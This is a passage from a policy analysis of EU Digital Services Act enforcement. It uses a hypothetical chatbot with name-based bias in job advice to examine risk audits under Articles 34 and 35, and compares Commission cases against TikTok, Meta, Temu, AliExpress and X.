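The link to Article 34 is straightforward, because ethnic origin is a protected ground under the right to non-discrimination. The dispute would be about severity. If the chatbot steers a nurse towards care assistant jobs, the nurse may ignore the suggestion, or may earn less for years. Researchers could give volunteers both kinds of advice and see which jobs they choose. The auditor doesn't have to find someone whose career suffered, since the law covers foreseeable effects. Users are unlikely to discover the problem, because each sees only their own answer.

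The fourth premise depends on what the provider did before the audit. If the provider never tested for name bias, it will struggle to argue that the problem was unforeseeable, given how much research exists on the subject. But if it tests for name bias before every release, and the disparity came from an update two weeks before the audit, its process may still have been diligent.

Finally, the provider could remove names from job questions before they reach the model. If a trial showed that this cut the gap from 5 points to 1 without making the advice worse, the provider would find it hard to justify not doing it. Telling the model to ignore a user's background would be a worse measure, because people with foreign diplomas might no longer be told how to get them recognised.

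There is no official list of approved measures to settle such arguments. In its second yearly report, the European Board for Digital Services describes what providers do about systemic risks but doesn't single out any practice as "best" or "good", as datalawgy points out in *DSA tracker #10*.

### TikTok's recommendations

The Commission hasn't yet published findings about a chatbot's answers, and the Grok proceedings are still open. But its recent cases against other services include most of the same steps.

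On 6 November 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had neither properly assessed nor reduced the risk of "rabbit holes" in its "For You" feed. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators studied about 20,000 videos and internal company records, with advice from specialists in mental health and system design. An official said that the investigators had not needed the exact algorithm. The Commission may therefore be able to prove a harmful pattern in a chatbot without examining the model's parameters, though it would probably still want the provider's records.

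The investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, so the case depends on the harm done by repetition. A single modest suggestion in the job advice also looks harmless. But TikTok's videos accumulate in one person's feed, while the disparity in job advice appears only when someone compares many people's answers.

TikTok had already identified the risk, which it calls "Concentrated Content". Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains why TikTok's 2025 risk assessment is still hard to evaluate. TikTok gave the broad category of "Online Engagement Risks" a single set of ratings: "Medium-High" for severity, "Likely" for probability, and "Medium" for the risk remaining after mitigation. Readers can't tell how far these ratings reflect repeated videos, or how the risk differs between minors and adults.

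The evidence for the lower final rating is also weak. TikTok relied partly on how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But its main measure against rabbit holes, "dispersion", spaces out similar videos that don't break the rules. Isola rightly objects that removals can't show whether dispersion works. A chatbot provider would make the same mistake if it cited the number of racist answers it had blocked as evidence that its job advice was fair.

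The Commission considers dispersion ineffective. It also found that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. As a remedy, it wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want, instead of on signals such as how long they watch.

An experiment on real users would be the best evidence of whether that remedy works. TikTok has run such experiments. According to an internal review mentioned by Martin and first reported by Bloomberg, about 10% of TikTok's users were kept as a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. A control group lets a company measure what a safeguard achieves, but leaves those users without it. The Commission can ask a company for existing results of this kind, which would avoid exposing anyone else to the risk.

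Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026) reports that TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate". The public can't easily judge who is right. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* explains that officials keep their specific test methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them, and that the Commission generally presumes the evidence it collects should stay confidential. TikTok, however, has the right to examine the evidence and reply.

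### Scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram

The European Commission's preliminary findings against Meta of 3 December 2026 include figures on real use. According to the Commission, millions of scam advertisements generated billions of impressions in the EU and exposed users to severe financial losses. If these figures are right, Meta can hardly argue that the problem is rare. The Commission used public evidence, Meta's answers to its questions, and complaints it received from the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators. The European consumer organisation BEUC says in *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns* that it had also supplied evidence.

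To show a lack of diligence, the Commission compared Meta's first four yearly risk assessments, found that the risk had remained largely unchanged, and concluded that Meta had failed to learn from experience. For instance, Meta lacked adequate measures to detect fake accounts that post scam advertisements in large numbers, often automatically. An auditor could use the same method on a chatbot provider. If the provider mentioned name bias in much the same words in four successive reports while the measured gap stayed at 5 points, the auditor would have good reason to doubt that it was managing the risk.

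The proposed remedies include verifying who is behind advertisements, making it easy to report suspected scams in bulk, sharing warning signals with banks, and training human reviewers. Many of these measures are ordinary, so Meta would have trouble arguing that they are impossible.

Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had removed 159 million advertisements and 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams in the past year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). It also said it already verifies advertisers. The removal figures don't contradict the Commission, because a company can remove many scams and still show users millions of others. Meta's point about verification is more relevant. The two sides probably disagree about how many advertisers Meta verifies and how well, and their public statements don't resolve this.

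Meta's revenue in 2025 was more than $200 billion, so the DSA's 6% limit would allow a fine of over $12 billion if the Commission confirms its findings.

### Tests in the Temu and AliExpress decisions

The Commission's final decisions on two marketplaces give a better idea of how it uses tests. In the Temu case, an independent organisation bought products on the Commission's behalf, much as a tester would send prompts to a chatbot. According to the Commission, a very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained chemicals above legal limits or had parts that could suffocate a child.

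A test of selected products doesn't give the failure rate for everything on Temu. The Commission also used data from customs and market surveillance authorities, which had found high rates of illegal products in the categories they tested. It then compared this evidence with Temu's risk assessment and concluded that Temu had seriously underestimated how often customers would encounter illegal products.

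A chatbot provider could face the same argument. If its risk assessment had rated name bias in job advice as "very unlikely", a sound test that found a 5-point gap would be evidence against that assessment. The Commission fined Temu only for its poor risk assessment, without having to show that a particular mitigation measure would have worked.

The AliExpress decision of July 2026 covers assessment and mitigation. According to CDE Almería's *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros*, AliExpress had relied on a single quantitative indicator, which didn't properly measure whether its moderation kept illegal products from appearing or returning. The Commission's tests also showed that AliExpress recommended or advertised many illegal products before it effectively removed them. On mitigation, the Commission found that sellers could avoid product checks by listing goods in the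 wrong category.

Jahangir (2026) reports in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* that AliExpress called the decision disproportionate and said it ignored the company's "sound risk management framework". A framework that looks sound on paper is a weak defence if it relies on the wrong measure. The Commission reduced the fine because the DSA is still new, but that will probably carry less weight in later cases.

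### Why the breaches by X were easier to prove

The Commission's first DSA fine, €120 million against X on 5 December 2025, didn't concern systemic risk. Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* lists the three duties that X broke:

- Article 25 forbids platforms to deceive users through the design of their interface. Anyone could get X's blue checkmark without X verifying who they were.
- Article 39 requires a public archive of advertisements, and X's wasn't transparent enough.
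- Article 40 gives researchers access to public data, and X's access was insufficient.

These duties require or forbid something fairly definite. The Polish regulator UKE notes in *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025) that the DSA doesn't oblige platforms to verify their users, but a platform must not mislead people into thinking it has. The Commission could compare what the checkmark meant with what X had checked. It didn't have to estimate how many people fell for an impostor, decide whether the harm was systemic, or show that X had managed a risk carelessly. It could check the advertising archive by looking for the required information. A chatbot provider could be in a similar position if its advertising archive didn't name who had paid for the ads.

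Even when a breach is easier to prove, the case can be slow and contested. The Commission took almost two years from opening the investigation to fining X, longer than the 19 months it took over Temu. The decision runs to 181 pages, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026). X accuses the Commission of a "superficial investigation" and a "tortured interpretation" of the DSA, in a statement quoted by Bitdefender. X's companies, X.AI Holdings and Musk himself have brought three separate actions before the EU courts, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. The judges could still reject the Commission's reading of even these more definite duties.

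### Which audit opinion would follow

An auditor would have to reach separate conclusions on Articles 34 and 35 from the same evidence. No auditor has yet published conclusions on a case like the job advice example, so the table shows what the rules seem to imply, assuming the rest of the provider's work is adequate.

| What the auditor finds | Assessment (Article 34) | Mitigation (Article 35) |
|---|---|---|
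| The gap disappears when the auditor repeats the test | Positive | Positive |
| The gap is real, but the provider had checked and found that the chatbot almost never knows users' names when it gives job advice | Positive | Positive |
| The provider never tested names, although a simple measure would have worked | Negative | Negative |
| The provider measured the gap properly but left a working measure unused | Positive | Negative |
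| The provider measured the gap and tried several measures, but none has worked well so far | Positive | Positive with comments |
| The provider has no logs, so the auditor can't tell whether the gap affects real users | Possibly no conclusion | Possibly no conclusion |

The last row shouldn't become an easy way to avoid a finding of non-compliance. If a provider keeps no record of how people use its chatbot, the auditor could reasonably ask how the provider assessed the risks at all, and might reach a negative conclusion on Article 34 for that reason.

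The third row also depends on the materiality threshold. If a provider assessed two hundred other risks well and missed only this one, the auditor has to decide whether the omission is serious enough to change the conclusion on the whole duty. When an auditor marks the threshold as "not applicable", as Deloitte did for Bing's systemic risk duties, readers can't tell how the auditor would decide.

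A negative conclusion on either article would make the overall opinion negative. The auditor might then recommend removing names from job questions and repeating the name test before each new model. The provider could retrain the model instead, if it explained how this addresses the gap in its audit implementation report, due a month later. If it ignored the recommendation, it would also break Article 37.

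After the negative opinion, the Commission would still have to open proceedings, gather its own evidence and give the provider a chance to reply before it could impose a fine. X's first audit contained negative conclusions on its systemic-risk duties, but by early December 2026 the Commission hadn't fined X for breaching them.

### Why a positive opinion doesn't bind the Commission

Article 56(2) gives the Commission the exclusive power to enforce the systemic risk duties, as Loyens & Loeff explains. Article 37 transfers none of this power to auditors. The *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) against X invokes Articles 73 and 74, under which the Commission establishes the breach and sets the fine. If an audit could prevent the Commission from doing so, a provider could avoid enforcement by choosing a lenient auditor.

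The Commission may also know things the auditor didn't. In the Meta case it had complaints from three national regulators, and in the Temu case it paid for its own product tests. An auditor needs only reasonable assurance and may have accepted the provider's benchmarks. The audit also covers a past period, and a chatbot that passed in May could be running a different model by September.

The Commission can find that a service breached its systemic-risk duties even if the audit reached no negative conclusion on them, as it did with AliExpress. In the first round of audits, X was the only service with negative conclusions on systemic risk. The Commission still fined AliExpress for breaching those duties, partly because of its risk assessments from 2023 and 2024. AliExpress's auditor may have left some of the duties without a conclusion because the Commission was already investigating.

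A positive audit opinion could help a provider avoid a fine. Under Article 74, the Commission can impose a fine only for an intentional or negligent breach, and a provider could argue that it reasonably relied on its auditor. The argument would be more convincing if the auditor had tested the chatbot rather than only read the company's procedures. It would fail if the provider had withheld its own bad test results.

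Auditors also have a role after the Commission finds a breach of the top-tier duties. The provider must then submit an action plan under Article 75, including an independent audit of whether it carries out the promised measures. The European Board for Digital Services has a month to give its opinion on the plan, and the Commission then makes the final decision. Jahangir reports that the Board thought some of the measures in X's plan were insufficient, but that the Commission accepted the plan after further clarifications.

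In *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design*, Chapman (2026) argues that fines alone won't change such companies and calls for measurable targets and independent monitoring. In the job advice example, the plan could require a gap below 1 point in three consecutive tests, each with new names. An auditor could check that much more easily than a promise to "reduce bias".

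### The power of private auditors

Some of these judgements may be too political to leave to a private firm. In the job advice example, an accounting firm would decide whether a 5-point gap is a systemic risk and whether removing names is proportionate. The firm is unelected and has no special expertise in discrimination. The provider might change its chatbot to avoid a negative opinion, even if a court would have found no breach. Such influence would be more worrying for answers about immigration or taxes, where an auditor's idea of balance could affect what millions of people read.

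Auditors have less formal power than this suggests. The provider can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons, the Commission can disagree with the opinion, and the EU courts can overrule the Commission. If auditors refused to judge substance, the decision about what counts as an acceptable gap would in practice fall to the provider, a private company with an even stronger interest in the result.

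This reply is convincing on the law but a little too optimistic about practice. Three accounting firms carried out nearly all of the first audits. If they all treated 5 points as acceptable, that number could become the industry standard before the Commission or a court had considered it. Since the providers pay these firms, the standard would probably be too lenient.

Auditors should therefore still judge substance, but keep their measurements separate from their value judgements. Whether the gap exists, how many people it affects and what the provider did about it are mostly questions of fact. Values partly determine whether the harm is serious enough to be systemic, and how much cost or inconvenience a measure may cause. The auditor can answer these questions too, as long as it states its standard and explains its choice. A regulator who thinks 5 points is too much, or a provider who thinks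 it is trivial, could then reject the auditor's standard and still use the measurement.
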